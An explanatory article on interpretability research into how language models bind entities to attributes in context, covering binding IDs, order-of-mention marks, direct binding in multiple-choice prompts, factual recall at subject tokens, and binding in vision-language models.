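# Where language models store which entity has which attribute

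## Entities, attributes and token positions

A language model predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Many texts describe several people or things, and a model can continue them correctly only if it keeps track of which description belongs to which person or thing. Researchers call this binding. The person or thing is the entity, and the property the text gives it is the attribute.

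*How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) studies binding with very short passages, such as "Alice lives in the capital city of France ..." To answer that Bob lives in Bangkok, the model needs two kinds of facts. It learned in training that Bangkok is the capital of Thailand, and that fact is stored in its weights, the numbers set during training. But it can only get from the passage that Bob goes with Thailand and Alice with France, so this pairing must be somewhere in the temporary values the model computes as it reads.

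The model computes a separate temporary vector for every word at every layer, so a model with 48 layers produces more than 800 vectors for the two sentences alone. For this passage, someone can't learn where Bob lives by reading a vector at the word "Bob", even though that is the natural place to look. This would be true for any model of the usual design, however capable.

### How information moves between positions

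A model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector and then updates that vector in a stack of layers. The vector at one token position after a given layer is the hidden state there. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the update that layer $l$ makes at position $i$ as

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

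The term $m$ comes from a small feed-forward network, the MLP, which works on each position separately. The term $a$ comes from attention, the only part of the layer that carries information from one position to another. Researchers also call the running sum the residual stream because each layer adds to it.

Attention works by matching. From each hidden state the model computes a query, a key and a value, which are three shorter vectors. The better the query at position $r$ matches the key at position $c$, the more of the value at $c$ flows into $r$:

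$$A_{rc} = \mathrm{softmax}_c\left(\frac{q_r \cdot k_c}{\sqrt{d}} + M_{rc}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors. Each layer runs several such matchings in parallel, in units called attention heads. The mask $M_{rc}$ is zero when $c$ is at or before $r$. When $c$ comes after $r$, the mask is minus infinity, which makes the weight $A_{rc}$ exactly zero. Each position can therefore draw only on itself and earlier positions.

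### What one-way attention rules out

The hidden state at "Alice" therefore depends only on "Alice" and whatever precedes it. Replacing "France" with "Peru" does not change that hidden state in any layer, so no method of reading hidden states can recover France from that position. A method might recover a guess, because training would probably lead a model to associate a name like Pierre with France, but the passage contributes nothing to that guess.

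The same goes for "Bob" and Thailand. But France comes earlier in the text, so the state at "Bob" may well contain France, and someone who searches that state for a country could mistake Alice's country for Bob's.

A model can first store the pairing of Bob with Thailand at the token "Thailand", where both names are available. It can also store the pairing at any later token, such as the full stop or a word of the question. The "Bob" in the question "Which city does Bob live in?" can draw on the whole passage, so it holds quite different information from the first "Bob".

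This only limits what a state could contain, and a model might store nothing about the pairing until a question about it appears. *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to expect some preparation. The model processes a story before it receives any questions, so it is useful to leave references at earlier tokens that a later token can look up, a retrieval the paper calls a lookback.

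When the entity follows its attribute, as in "France is home to Alice", the state at "Alice" could hold both. Feng and Steinhardt's test passages include this order, in sentences of the form "The square is green" with questions about which shape is green. Here the colour is treated as the entity and the shape as its attribute. Another of their templates names both people before either country, so neither name's state can hold a country.

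### Content, mark or pair

The state at "Thailand" presumably holds the attribute's content, in this case the country. If it also carries information about who lives there, that information may be a mark that links the country to an entity without naming the entity. The same mark would then appear at "Bob", and the model would connect Bob with Thailand by matching the marks. Alternatively, the state may hold the full pair, Bob together with Thailand.

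These cases differ in which hidden states someone has to read to match Thailand to Bob. If the state holds the pair, that one vector is enough. If it holds the country and a mark, the vector shows that Thailand belongs to, say, the second person in the passage, and identifying that person also requires reading the state at "Bob". If it holds the country alone, the link must be somewhere else.

Feng and Steinhardt concluded that on passages like the one about Alice and Bob, models rely on marks, which they named binding IDs. They also found a case where one position holds the full pair. They gave a model a multiple-choice prompt that listed the options before the film review to classify, for example "C: Negative" and then "A: Positive". The model had to bind each letter to its option. They then ran a second prompt with the letters exchanged, and copied across only the hidden states at the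 end of each option word and at the white space after it. That was enough to switch the model's answers almost completely. The text at those tokens was identical in the two prompts, and "Negative" came first in both, so content plus a mark for the first or second option would have been identical too, and the copying would have changed nothing. The copied states must have contained the letter. (The model here was Tulu-13b. LLaMA-30b, which Feng and Steinhardt used for most of their work, could not do the task in this format.)

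Prakash and colleagues describe an intermediate case, using stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink. The token that names the drink holds more than a single mark, because it holds references to both the character and the container. But these references record order of mention, such as "first character", and the character's name is stored elsewhere.

### Facts the model learned in training

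There is good evidence that an entity's own token holds its attributes when those attributes come from the model's weights rather than from the text. For example, a model that reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" will continue with "Seattle", though the text never mentions Seattle. The weights can supply this fact as soon as the name is complete, so one-way attention doesn't prevent the name's last token from holding it.

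Meng and colleagues located this step using a method they call causal tracing. They ran GPT-2 XL on about a thousand factual statements and scrambled the subject's name with random noise, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Then they restored one hidden state at a time to its clean value. Restoring the layer 15 state at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 points. Most of the effect at that position came from the MLPs (a peak of 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention).

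Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, identified the same token position by a different method. When they blocked attention from the prompt's final token to the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the correct answer fell by up to 60%. They also projected the state at the subject's last token onto the vocabulary and examined the 50 highest-scoring items. In the later layers, close to half of these were related to the subject. For "Iron Man", they included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) point out in *Summing Up the Facts* that the model does this before it processes the part of the prompt that specifies which fact is needed, so it loads many attributes at once.

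Later work has mostly confirmed the importance of the subject's last token but has complicated nearly all the other findings. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, compared 17 models and again found strong effects at that token, but in models based on Qwen the early attention layers contributed more there than the MLPs. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports the same early site in four models that fill in masked words instead of generating text from left to right.

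The choice of layer has less support. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) traced 652 facts in GPT-J and then overwrote them by editing weights. How strongly a fact traced to a layer barely predicted how well an edit at that layer worked. This weakens the case that tracing finds the best layer for changing a fact. It doesn't test the choice of token position, because they compared layers using the strongest effect across all tokens.

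Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, studied how LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B process an entity's tokens when recalling facts from training. On average, the entity needed no further processing after roughly layer 5 of 32 in LLaMA and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen, but the state at that layer was often not enough by itself. When they replaced the entity's states in all the earlier layers with another entity's, LLaMA lost the right answer in 44.5% of cases and Qwen in 56%, which means that later tokens had also been using those earlier states.

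The relation also contributes to the answer. Chughtai and colleagues found that some attention heads in Pythia-2.8b use only the relation, such as "is in the country of", and raise the scores of many countries regardless of the subject. The right answer scores highest because information from the subject also raises its score, and the contributions add up.

Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, tested how a year in the prompt affects which fact a model recalls from training. They used prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", where the year comes before the name. They took the hidden state at the last token of the name from a run with one year and put it into a run with another. In all four models they tested, this raised the score of the club that was right for the first year, lowered the score of the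 club that was right for the second, and left the scores of the player's other clubs about the same. A general "year" component, estimated from other people's names, reproduced at most about a quarter of the effect. So entity tokens do take in earlier context, in a form specific to the entity. The state at "Alice" doesn't include France because "France" comes later in the passage.

### Four tools and what they can show

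Most of the evidence on binding comes from four methods, and they support different conclusions.

In an interchange intervention, researchers run the model on two different texts and replace a hidden state in one run with the corresponding state from the other. Suppose a second passage puts Bob in Peru. If moving its state at "Peru" into the position of "Thailand" changes the answer from Bangkok to Lima, the state carries information that the rest of the computation uses. The result does not show whether that information is the country, a mark or the full pair. Distinguishing these requires a careful choice of the two texts, as in the multiple-choice experiment. Hochman and colleagues caution that in their own interventions, a path that works when researchers force the model onto it may play no part in an ordinary run.

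Attention blocking stops one token position from attending to another. Geva and colleagues, who call it attention knockout, set the attention mask between the two positions to minus infinity for a few neighbouring layers and measure how far the probability of the right answer drops. A drop shows that the answer depends on information passing between those positions in those layers. It does not show what the information is or where it originated, since the attended position may have received it from elsewhere. The absence of a drop is only weak evidence that the answer does not depend on information from the attended position, because that information may have moved in an earlier layer or through a third token.

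A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from a hidden state. For example, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind trained one on the state at the last token of athletes' names to predict which of three sports each played, using 80% of the names for training and the rest for testing. If a probe succeeds, the state contains the information in a form that a simple classifier can extract, but the model may never use it. A probe is also limited to the categories its makers chose in advance.

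*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) expresses a hidden state in words by inserting it in place of X in a separate inspection prompt, such as "The capital of X is", and letting the model continue. That prompt contains none of the original passage, so any information from the passage in the answer must have come through the inserted state. But the model can also add its own knowledge. If the state at "Thailand" yields "Bangkok", the state may have encoded only the country, and the model may have supplied the capital.

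In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B only the original text and the question, with no hidden state, and it correctly answered 64% of questions about six kinds of fact. Patchscopes, using hidden states from the same model, answered 38% correctly. They also found that a trained model could often reconstruct enough of the input text from hidden states to answer such questions. A model could not have learned Bob's country in training, so it could not answer from memory. But an inspecting model could still recover the words of the passage from the state at "Thailand" and work out the pairing itself, whether or not the original model had ever linked Bob with Thailand.

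## Swapping hidden states in two-entity passages: binding IDs

Feng and Steinhardt introduced the idea of binding IDs in 2023. They ran most of their experiments on LLaMA-30b and also tested other LLaMA models and the Pythia family. These models are weak by current standards, but most later work on binding starts from these experiments, even where it revises their conclusions.

Each prompt contained a passage like the one about Alice and Bob, a question ("Which city does Bob live in?") and the beginning of an answer ("Bob lives in the city of").

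### The hypothesis

Feng and Steinhardt proposed that the model numbers the pairs in a passage and adds a vector for the number to the vector for the content:

$$\Gamma_E(e,k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad \Gamma_A(a,k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

Here $\Gamma_E(e,k)$ is the hidden state at the token for entity $e$ in pair number $k$, and $\Gamma_A(a,k)$ is the hidden state at the token for attribute $a$ in that pair. The vectors $f_E(e)$ and $f_A(a)$ represent content, such as Bob or Thailand. The vectors $b_E(k)$ and $b_A(k)$ together make up binding ID $k$. Counting from zero, the four states in the running example would be:

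| Token | Hidden state | What it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | $f_E(\text{Alice}) + b_E(0)$ | the name Alice, ID 0 |
| France | $f_A(\text{France}) + b_A(0)$ | the country France, ID 0 |
| Bob | $f_E(\text{Bob}) + b_E(1)$ | the name Bob, ID 1 |
| Thailand | $f_A(\text{Thailand}) + b_A(1)$ | the country Thailand, ID 1 |

To answer a question about Bob, the model would find Bob's ID, look for the attribute with the same ID, and read off Thailand.

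The two vectors that make up an ID, such as $b_E(1)$ and $b_A(1)$, could point in quite different directions, as long as some later part of the model matches them. Comparing the raw state at "Thailand" with the raw states at the two names therefore may not reveal whose country it is.

The ID at "Bob" also can't depend on Thailand, which comes later in the text. The model must pick that ID from what it has already read, for example from the fact that the passage has already introduced one person. (Later studies concluded that the ID records order of mention, and call it an ordering ID.)

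The hypothesis includes the strong claim that only the content and the ID in these states affect the answer. The state at "Thailand" might well contain Bob's name, since attention allows it, but the model would not use the name from that state.

### Replacing one state at a time

Feng and Steinhardt began with interchange interventions. They replaced the hidden states at one token, in all layers at once, with those from another passage. The model then processed the question while attending to the altered set of states.

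They kept the states at all the other passage tokens fixed. In an ordinary run, a change at "France" would affect every later token, including "Bob" and "Thailand". With those states fixed, any change in the answer must come from tokens in the question or answer attending to the replaced state.

Suppose the other passage puts Carol in Italy and Dave in Peru, and the states at "Peru" replace the ones at "Thailand". The binding ID hypothesis predicts that the model will now answer that Bob lives in Lima and Alice still lives in Paris, because the state at "Peru" carries ID 1, like the state it replaced. In LLaMA-30b, the new attribute did become the likely answer for the entity in that pair, and the other entity's answer stayed the same. Likewise, when Dave's states replaced Bob's, the model answered that Dave lives in Bangkok.

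This is good evidence that the model was not using a full entity-attribute pair stored at the attribute. The state at "Peru" came from a passage in which Dave lived there. If the model had relied on a stored pair "Dave, Peru", it would have had no country to give for Bob.

Feng and Steinhardt also replaced the hidden states of an entity and its attribute together. When asked about the new entity, the model then answered with the new attribute. When asked about the original entity, it gave all the candidate answers roughly equal probabilities. The frozen states at the other tokens still came from the original passage, so the full stop after "Thailand" might have held a record that Bob lives there, but any such record was not enough for the model to answer.

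### Changing where a state appears to be

In all of these swaps, the second country replaced another second country, so the model might have no ID and instead pair each name with the nearest country after it. To test this, Feng and Steinhardt changed the states' apparent positions.

They could do this because LLaMA and Pythia models do not add position to the hidden states. Instead, these models rotate each query and key by an amount that depends on the token's position, at the moment they compute an attention score:

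$$q_m^\top k_n = (R_m W_q x_m)^\top (R_n W_k x_n)$$

The vectors $x_m$ and $x_n$ are the hidden states at positions $m$ and $n$, the matrices $W_q$ and $W_k$ turn them into a query and a key, and $R_m$ and $R_n$ are the rotations for those positions. Replacing $R_n$ with the rotation for another position makes the state $x_n$ appear to be at that position, without changing its contents.

Feng and Steinhardt moved the states of the two names towards each other step by step until they had swapped positions, then did the same with the two countries. If the model paired names with countries by position, the answers should have reversed. Moving the names changed almost nothing. Moving the countries had a small, gradual effect, but it shifted the answers towards whichever country had moved later in the text, no matter whom the question was about.

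They treat this effect as a bias, not as part of binding. A plausible cause is that the rotations weaken attention to distant tokens. Their accuracy measure corrects for the bias by subtracting each answer's median log probability across questions before comparing the answers. The correction uses no information about who lives where, so it can't itself match people to places.

However, the experiment changes only the position that the model applies when it looks up a state. The model had already computed the state in its original place, so an ID that amounts to "second in the passage" would not change when the state is moved.

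Feng and Steinhardt argue informally that the two findings imply that binding IDs exist. If the hidden state of the second country in one passage can be swapped into any other, and its position doesn't matter at lookup, then the state must contain something, the binding ID, that determines which name the country goes with and doesn't depend on the particular country or name.

### Exchanging only the IDs

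A more direct test is to change the ID and leave the content alone. No one can observe $b_A(1)$ separately, but if the model simply adds the ID to the content, the difference between two IDs is easy to obtain. Take the same country $a$ as the second attribute in one passage and as the first in another, and subtract:

$$\Delta_A(1) = \Gamma_A(a,1) - \Gamma_A(a,0) = b_A(1) - b_A(0)$$

Feng and Steinhardt averaged over 500 samples with varying countries so that differences in content would cancel out. Adding $\Delta_A(1)$ to the state at "France" should change its binding ID from 0 to 1, and subtracting it from the state at "Thailand" should change that ID from 1 to 0. They also computed a matching vector, $\Delta_E(1)$, for the names.

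They scored the model's answers against the original passage:

| Change to the hidden states | Accuracy, first person | Accuracy, second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Exchange the countries' IDs | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Exchange the names' IDs | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Exchange both | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Random vectors on the countries | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Random vectors on the names | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Random vectors on both | 0.97 | 1.00 |

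The scoring compares only the two answers that fit the passage, so random guessing would score about 0.5. A score near zero means the model almost always gave the other person's city. Exchanging the IDs of both the people and the countries restored the correct answers, because Alice and France then shared ID 1 and Bob and Thailand shared ID 0. So the answer depends on whether the IDs match, and neither ID determines it alone. The random vectors had the same length as the real differences, which rules out that any change of that size reverses the answers.

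This experiment is the best evidence in the paper because it moves the ID alone. Replacing whole states shows that the attribute's position holds what the model needs, but it moves the content and the ID together. The exchange also confirms that the content and the ID are added together, as in the formulas, at least to a good approximation.

Swapping the IDs also changed answers that required more reasoning. Feng and Steinhardt gave the larger LLaMA-65b a passage that said only that Elizabeth lives in the capital of France. The question added facts such as "The person living in Paris likes tan" and then asked which colour Elizabeth likes. Accuracy for the two people was 0.73 and 0.79 without any change, between 0.24 and 0.28 with the IDs swapped on one side, and 0.71 and 0.77 with the IDs swapped on both. The low scores are roughly what a model with the usual error rate would get if it reasoned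 from the reversed pairing.

They also tested sentences that link three things, such as "Carol from Italy likes arts. Samuel from Italy likes swimming." In each test, one of the three (here the country) was the same in both sentences, the question named another, and the model had to supply the third. All six ways of assigning these roles gave the same pattern. Exchanging the IDs on one side reduced accuracy from 1.00 to 0.03 or less, and exchanging them on both sides restored it to at least 0.99. Because one term was constant, the model still had only two pairs to distinguish, so these tests don't show how it would handle a question that needs two terms to identify the right sentence.

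### Which vectors can serve as IDs

Random vectors do nothing. To find out which vectors do work, Feng and Steinhardt used the smaller LLaMA-13b. They gave both pairs in a two-person passage the same ID, which reduced the model to guessing. Then they added new candidate IDs to the two pairs and checked whether the model could tell the pairs apart again.

They built the candidates by combining two difference vectors, $\Delta(1)$ and $\Delta(2)$, taken from passages with three people. Accuracy stayed near 50% when the candidates for the two pairs were close together and was consistently high when they were far apart. This held even for combinations with negative coefficients, which lie well outside the region between the model's own IDs.

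So the model seems to have a continuous region of valid IDs rather than a short fixed list, and what matters is how far apart two IDs are. Feng and Steinhardt speculated that certain attention heads compare the IDs, since an attention score is a product of two projected states and could measure such a distance. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) later recovered subspaces for binding signals in the query-key space, where this comparison would take place.

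The IDs also transfer between tasks. For this test Feng and Steinhardt used capital-city passages with three people, where guessing gives an accuracy of 0.33. They erased the IDs from the hidden states and put in ID differences that they had computed from other tasks:

| Source of the ID vectors | Example of the source text | Accuracy on capital cities |
|---|---|---|
| Capital cities (same task) | Alice lives in the capital city of France. | 0.88 |
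| Names first, then countries | Alice and Bob live in the capital cities of France and Thailand respectively. | 0.87 |
| Food | Alice likes eating the apple. | 0.80 |
| Coloured shapes | The square is green. | 0.71 |
| Biographies | About Alice: (a sentence describing Alice's work) | 0.47 |
| Zero vector | none | 0.30 |
| Random vector | none | 0.31 |

Most surprisingly, binding IDs from the sentences about shapes also worked on passages about where people live, though less well. The shape sentences mention no people or places, and they put the attribute before the entity. The model apparently uses much the same vectors to keep pairs apart whatever the pairs are about.

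The poor result for biographies is probably due to their length rather than to different IDs. A biography runs over many tokens, so Feng and Steinhardt had no single attribute token from which to estimate the ID, and they did not expect the attribute vectors from this task to work.

### Smaller, newer and purpose-built models

Feng and Steinhardt repeated the exchange in Pythia and LLaMA models of different sizes, using three people and shifting the IDs round by one place. The answers followed the shift more reliably as the models got larger. Feng and Steinhardt concluded that every sufficiently large model in the two families uses binding IDs, and that the smallest ones don't.

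Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, found a similar divide in the Pythia models by a different method. They gave the models lists of six entity-attribute pairs, some distracting text and then a question about one entity. They trained probes to predict the right attribute from a middle-layer state at the last token of the question. In the models with 1, 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters, the probes ended at about 65 to 71% accuracy, compared with 17% for picking one of the six attributes at random. In the models with 160 and 410 million parameters, they ended at or barely above 17%.

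This supports the claim about size, but it concerns the attribute at the question, after the model has looked it up, not the IDs in the passage. A successful probe also doesn't imply that the model answers correctly. The fully trained 1.4-billion-parameter model answered only about 32% of these questions correctly.

Binding IDs also appear in newer models. In *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, Oh and Demberg (2026) tested two Gemma and two Llama 3 models on passages about boxes and their contents. They changed the ID inside selected attention heads instead of in the whole hidden state. This redirected the model's attention to a different object and moved the answer towards it. In the Gemma models, the ID showed up clearly in both the queries and the keys of these heads, while in the Llama models it was mainly in the keys. The two families seem to share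 the general scheme, though they implement it somewhat differently.

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, examined why models develop binding IDs. They trained small networks from scratch on sequences like "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the correct continuation is "tall". The real sequences used arbitrary tokens in new pairings each time, so memorising which tokens go together did not help. They then changed the ID at the final token, which names the entity being asked about, by subtracting the average state for "first entity" and adding the average state for "second entity" (or the reverse).

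With varied training data, this switched the answer to the other entity's attribute 100% of the time, even for entities that Li and Webb had not used to compute the averages. It did so 23% of the time with a vocabulary of only five tokens, and 44% of the time when each training token served only as an entity or only as an attribute. A plain network with no attention also reached 100%.

So the mechanism probably depends more on the variety of the training data than on the transformer design, which makes it less surprising that unrelated model families share it. However, we can learn little from the network without attention about where an ID is stored, because it mixes all the tokens into one vector and has no separate state for each. In the transformer, Li and Webb found that the token naming the entity in question gets its ID in the first layer. Their sequences were only five tokens long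 and had no grammar to work out, so we should expect this to happen much later in a large model reading ordinary text.

### Which tokens carry the ID

From the evidence so far, models seem to store the entity's ID at the entity's token and the attribute's ID at the attribute's token. Feng and Steinhardt's experiments complicate this account in two ways.

They found that the token right after the entity, such as "lives" in "Bob lives in the capital city of Thailand", also carries the entity's ID. Whenever they replaced or edited an entity, including in the experiments above, they changed the states at both tokens, so the results do not show that the state at "Bob" alone is enough. Someone looking for Bob's ID should also read the state at the next token.

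An attribute can also take up more than one token. In the biography task, it is usually a whole sentence from which the model has to infer the person's occupation. Replacing the entity's states had the predicted effect, but replacing the attribute's did not, because the experiment replaced only the first token of the biography and left the rest in place. The first token is an unpromising choice anyway, because one-way attention prevents it from reflecting anything later in the description. The last token could in principle hold a summary of the description together with the ID, but this experiment did not test it.

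Exchanging IDs also worked in passages that name both people before either country, such as "Alice and Bob live in the capital cities of France and Thailand respectively". The model must have given the two names different IDs within a single sentence, before it had read any country, and then given each country the ID of the right name. Ordinary capital-city passages can't show this, because each name shares a sentence with its country and the model might mark everything in one sentence with the same ID.

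### Direct binding in multiple-choice questions

The multiple-choice task that lists the options before the film review is the exception. Feng and Steinhardt call its mechanism direct binding, because the state at the end of the option holds both the option and its letter, without a binding ID to link them.

They located it by varying how much of each option line's hidden states they copied from the prompt with the letters exchanged. Copying only the states for the last piece of the word ("ative" in "Negative") and the white space after it worked almost as well as copying the whole line. This shorter copy left out the letter's own state, so the model evidently did not retrieve the answer from it.

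The letter comes before the option in each line, so one-way attention allows the end of the option to hold both. The same is true of "Bob" and "Thailand", but there the model relied on IDs. It is unclear why the two cases differ. The difference in task or the difference in model could be responsible. The multiple-choice result comes from Tulu-13b, which its developers had fine-tuned to follow instructions, while the comparison of binding IDs across models covered only Pythia and LLaMA.

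In the usual multiple-choice format, the question comes before the options, and the model seems to bring in the letter later. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, studied this format in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They trained probes to predict the winning option from the states just after the last option and from the states just before the answer, then shuffled the letters without retraining the probes. After the shuffle, the probes on the earlier states still identified the option's position but not its letter, while those on the later states identified its letter but not its position. Wong and colleagues conclude that the model chooses an option first and attaches the letter afterwards.

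This conflicts with direct binding less than it may seem to. The model can judge each option as it reads it when the question comes first, and it needs only one letter at the end, but when the options come first it has to keep every letter with its option until the review arrives. The probes also can't show that the letter is absent at the end of the options, because the first option was always A and the second always B in the training prompts. A probe could succeed there by learning position alone, then fail on shuffled letters even if the state contained them.

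Direct binding makes it easier to read out which entity has which attribute, because one hidden state contains the whole pair. But the evidence for direct binding comes from a single experiment with one model.

### Frozen states and short passages

In an ordinary run, the hidden states of later tokens may contain copies of information about an entity or its attribute. *Slot Machines* (2026) reports such copies on the tokens of the next entity. Feng and Steinhardt's method freezes the later states, leaving any such copies as they were in the original passage, so it can't reveal whether they exist or what they contain.

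However, the freezing makes the positive results more convincing. Any copies still held the original pairing, yet the model answered according to the altered states. If it had relied mainly on copies, the swaps would have failed. So for simple questions about who lives where, the model seems to retrieve the information from the tokens where the passage states it. It might use the copies for other kinds of questions.

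Oh and Demberg provide some support from a different kind of experiment. When they traced the answer in the passages about boxes, the object's own token still affected the final prediction in the later layers. This suggests that the model fetched the object from where the passage first mentioned it rather than from a copy at the box's name.

A more serious limitation is that all of Feng and Steinhardt's passages had two or three entities. With two, a model only needs to distinguish "this one" from "the other one", so a very crude ID is enough. *Mixing Mechanisms* reports that retrieval by position in the passage becomes unreliable for entities in the middle of longer lists, and that models also use other signals. The near-perfect scores on passages about two people may therefore not hold for passages about ten.

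### Binding between images and text

The same problem can arise in a vision-language model when part of the information is in a picture. An image encoder divides the picture into patches and turns each one into a vector, and the language model processes these vectors alongside the text tokens. An object in the picture therefore occupies a block of token positions.

*Investigating Mechanisms for In-Context Vision Language Binding* (Saravanan, Tapaswi and Gandhi, 2025) repeated Feng and Steinhardt's experiments in such a model, LLaVA-OneVision-7B. Each image showed two solid objects, for example a green sphere and a red cube. The text read "The green object contains item P. The red object contains item I." The question was which item the sphere contains. The word "sphere" doesn't appear in those two sentences, so the model has to use the colour to connect the shape in the image with the item.

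Saravanan and colleagues replaced the states at the patches of the green sphere with those of a differently coloured cone from another image, and kept everything else frozen. Before the swap, a question about the cone gave the two items similar probabilities, since the image contained no cone. After it, the sphere's item was about 45 times as likely as the other one. The model now linked the cone to the sphere's item, even though the colour at those patches no longer matched the text. This fits the hypothesis that the patches carry an ID along with the object's appearance.

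Exchanging only the IDs also worked much as it had in text. Exchanging them between the two objects, or between the two items, reduced accuracy from 1.00 to 0.05 or less. Making both exchanges restored it to 1.00 for one object and 0.95 for the other, and random vectors had no effect. Saravanan and colleagues estimated the ID vectors from a separate set of shapes, colours and letters, so the vectors can't have depended on the particular objects in the test.

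The study's evidence about the colour words is weaker. Exchanging their IDs changed nothing, as Saravanan and colleagues had predicted, because the object and the item still shared an ID. But the same thing would have happened if the colour words had carried no ID. The result does show that the model no longer used these words when it answered. The model must have used the colour earlier, while reading the text, to give each item the right ID, and the frozen states already contained the outcome of that step.

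The patches were also a less exact location than a word. Each object covered a block of five by five patches in each of two crops of the image, and the swaps worked best when Saravanan and colleagues included three more patches on every side. Later work suggests why the surrounding patches could matter. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (2025) found that vision-language models use an object's place in the image as its ID. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) then traced where models store this information, using images of three objects in a row or column and questions about which object is to one side of another.

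Cui and colleagues found that exchanging the patches of the left and right objects reliably changed the answer only when they also exchanged the strips of background around the objects. The image encoder had spread the information about order over patches that show only background. When the researchers removed this information from the encoder's output, the language model partly rebuilt it in its middle layers at the patches of the objects, and exchanging those patches alone was then enough to switch the answer.

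## What a binding ID encodes: order of mention and type of relation

Feng and Steinhardt numbered the binding IDs 0 and 1 only as labels. Their experiments showed that "Bob" and "Thailand" have matching binding IDs, but not how the second pair's ID differs from the first's.

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, concluded that the mark, which they called the ordering ID, records order of mention. On this account, "Alice" matches "France" because each is the first of its kind in the passage, and "Bob" matches "Thailand" because each is the second.

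### Finding a direction for order

The passages list objects in boxes. One starts with "The coffee is in Box Z", followed by a stone in Box M and a map in Box H, and continues in the same way for seven pairs. The boxes are the entities and their contents are the attributes. The question at the end of each passage is a statement for the model to complete, such as "Box Z contains the".

For each of 1,000 passages, Dai and colleagues took one layer's hidden state at the box's letter in the question. They then ran principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Although PCA is given no information about which box came first, the states in the middle layers of Llama2-7B, especially layer 8, lined up by the box's place in the list, whatever its letter. They found similar patterns in Llama3-8B, Qwen1.5-7B, Pythia-6.9B and Float-7B, a model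 fine-tuned on code.

### Moving a state along the direction

To test whether the model uses this direction, they edited the state at "Z" in the question:

$$x^* = x + \alpha B^\top (Bx + \beta v)$$

Here $x$ is the original state, $B$ projects it into the subspace that PCA found, $v$ is one step along the ordering direction, $\beta$ is the number of steps and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. The text stayed the same. If the direction holds the order that the model looks up, each extra step should make it answer with the next object in the list. For the passage about coffee, Llama2-7B answered as follows:

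| Steps | Object at that place in the list | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | coffee | coffee |
| 1 | stone | stone |
| 2 | map | map |
| 3 | coat | map |
| 4 | string | string |
| 5 | watch | watch |
| 6 | meat | meat |

The miss at step 3 is typical. Answers in other passages also sometimes repeat one object and skip another. Dai and colleagues explain that each place in the list covers a range of values along the direction, so a step of fixed size can stop short of the next range or jump over it. This fits Feng and Steinhardt's finding that models confuse IDs that lie close together.

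Dai and colleagues show the success rates only in bar charts, without exact figures. After three steps, the fourth object was the most common answer, and each object's score generally peaked at about the number of steps that matched its place in the list. The results were similar in the other four models and in passages about people who sell, move or push objects.

The edit is quite heavy. If the state's original value along the ordering direction is $s$, the formula changes it to $(1+\alpha)s + \alpha\beta v$. With the settings for Llama2-7B ($\alpha = 3$), this quadruples the original value before adding any steps. A gentler edit, which added the average difference between the states for, say, the fourth box and the first, had similar effects.

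The gentler edit is close to Feng and Steinhardt's method, since their ID differences between the first and second countries were already differences in order of mention.

But the two experiments changed different tokens. Feng and Steinhardt edited the passage, where the model stores the marks. Dai and colleagues edited the question, so their experiment showed which mark the model looks for. They acknowledge that it can't explain how the model encodes order in the passage.

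### Order of mention is different from token position

A box that comes later in the list also sits at a later token position, so the direction might simply record position. Dai and colleagues tested this in three ways:

- They put filler such as "I will find out that" in front of the passage. The value along the direction still correlated strongly with the box's place in the list, and had almost no correlation with the length of the filler.
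- They repeated a fixed statement, such as "the PC is in Box Z", which pushes later boxes along without introducing a new one. This let them compare boxes with different places in the list at the same token position, and the states still lined up by order.
- They inserted a run of interjections ("ah, ah, ...") after the first pair. If one step moved the model's target to a later token position, it would now land on an interjection. The model still tended to answer with the second object.

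So the model seems to track the order in which boxes are mentioned, not their token positions. This helps reconcile an ID based on order with Feng and Steinhardt's finding that exchanging the apparent positions of two names hardly changed the answers.

Changing where a state appears to be in the text doesn't change its ordering ID. Feng and Steinhardt changed only the rotation that the model applies at lookup, and the model had already stored the ordering ID in the state while processing the text in its original order. The state at "Thailand" therefore still encodes "second", even if it appears to come before the state at "France".

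Changing the mark requires editing the model's state, as in the ID exchange, or changing the text. If Bob's sentence came first, the model would presumably mark "Bob" and "Thailand" as first. Both results can be right because the model looks up an attribute by a mark inside its state, and that mark comes from the order of mention.

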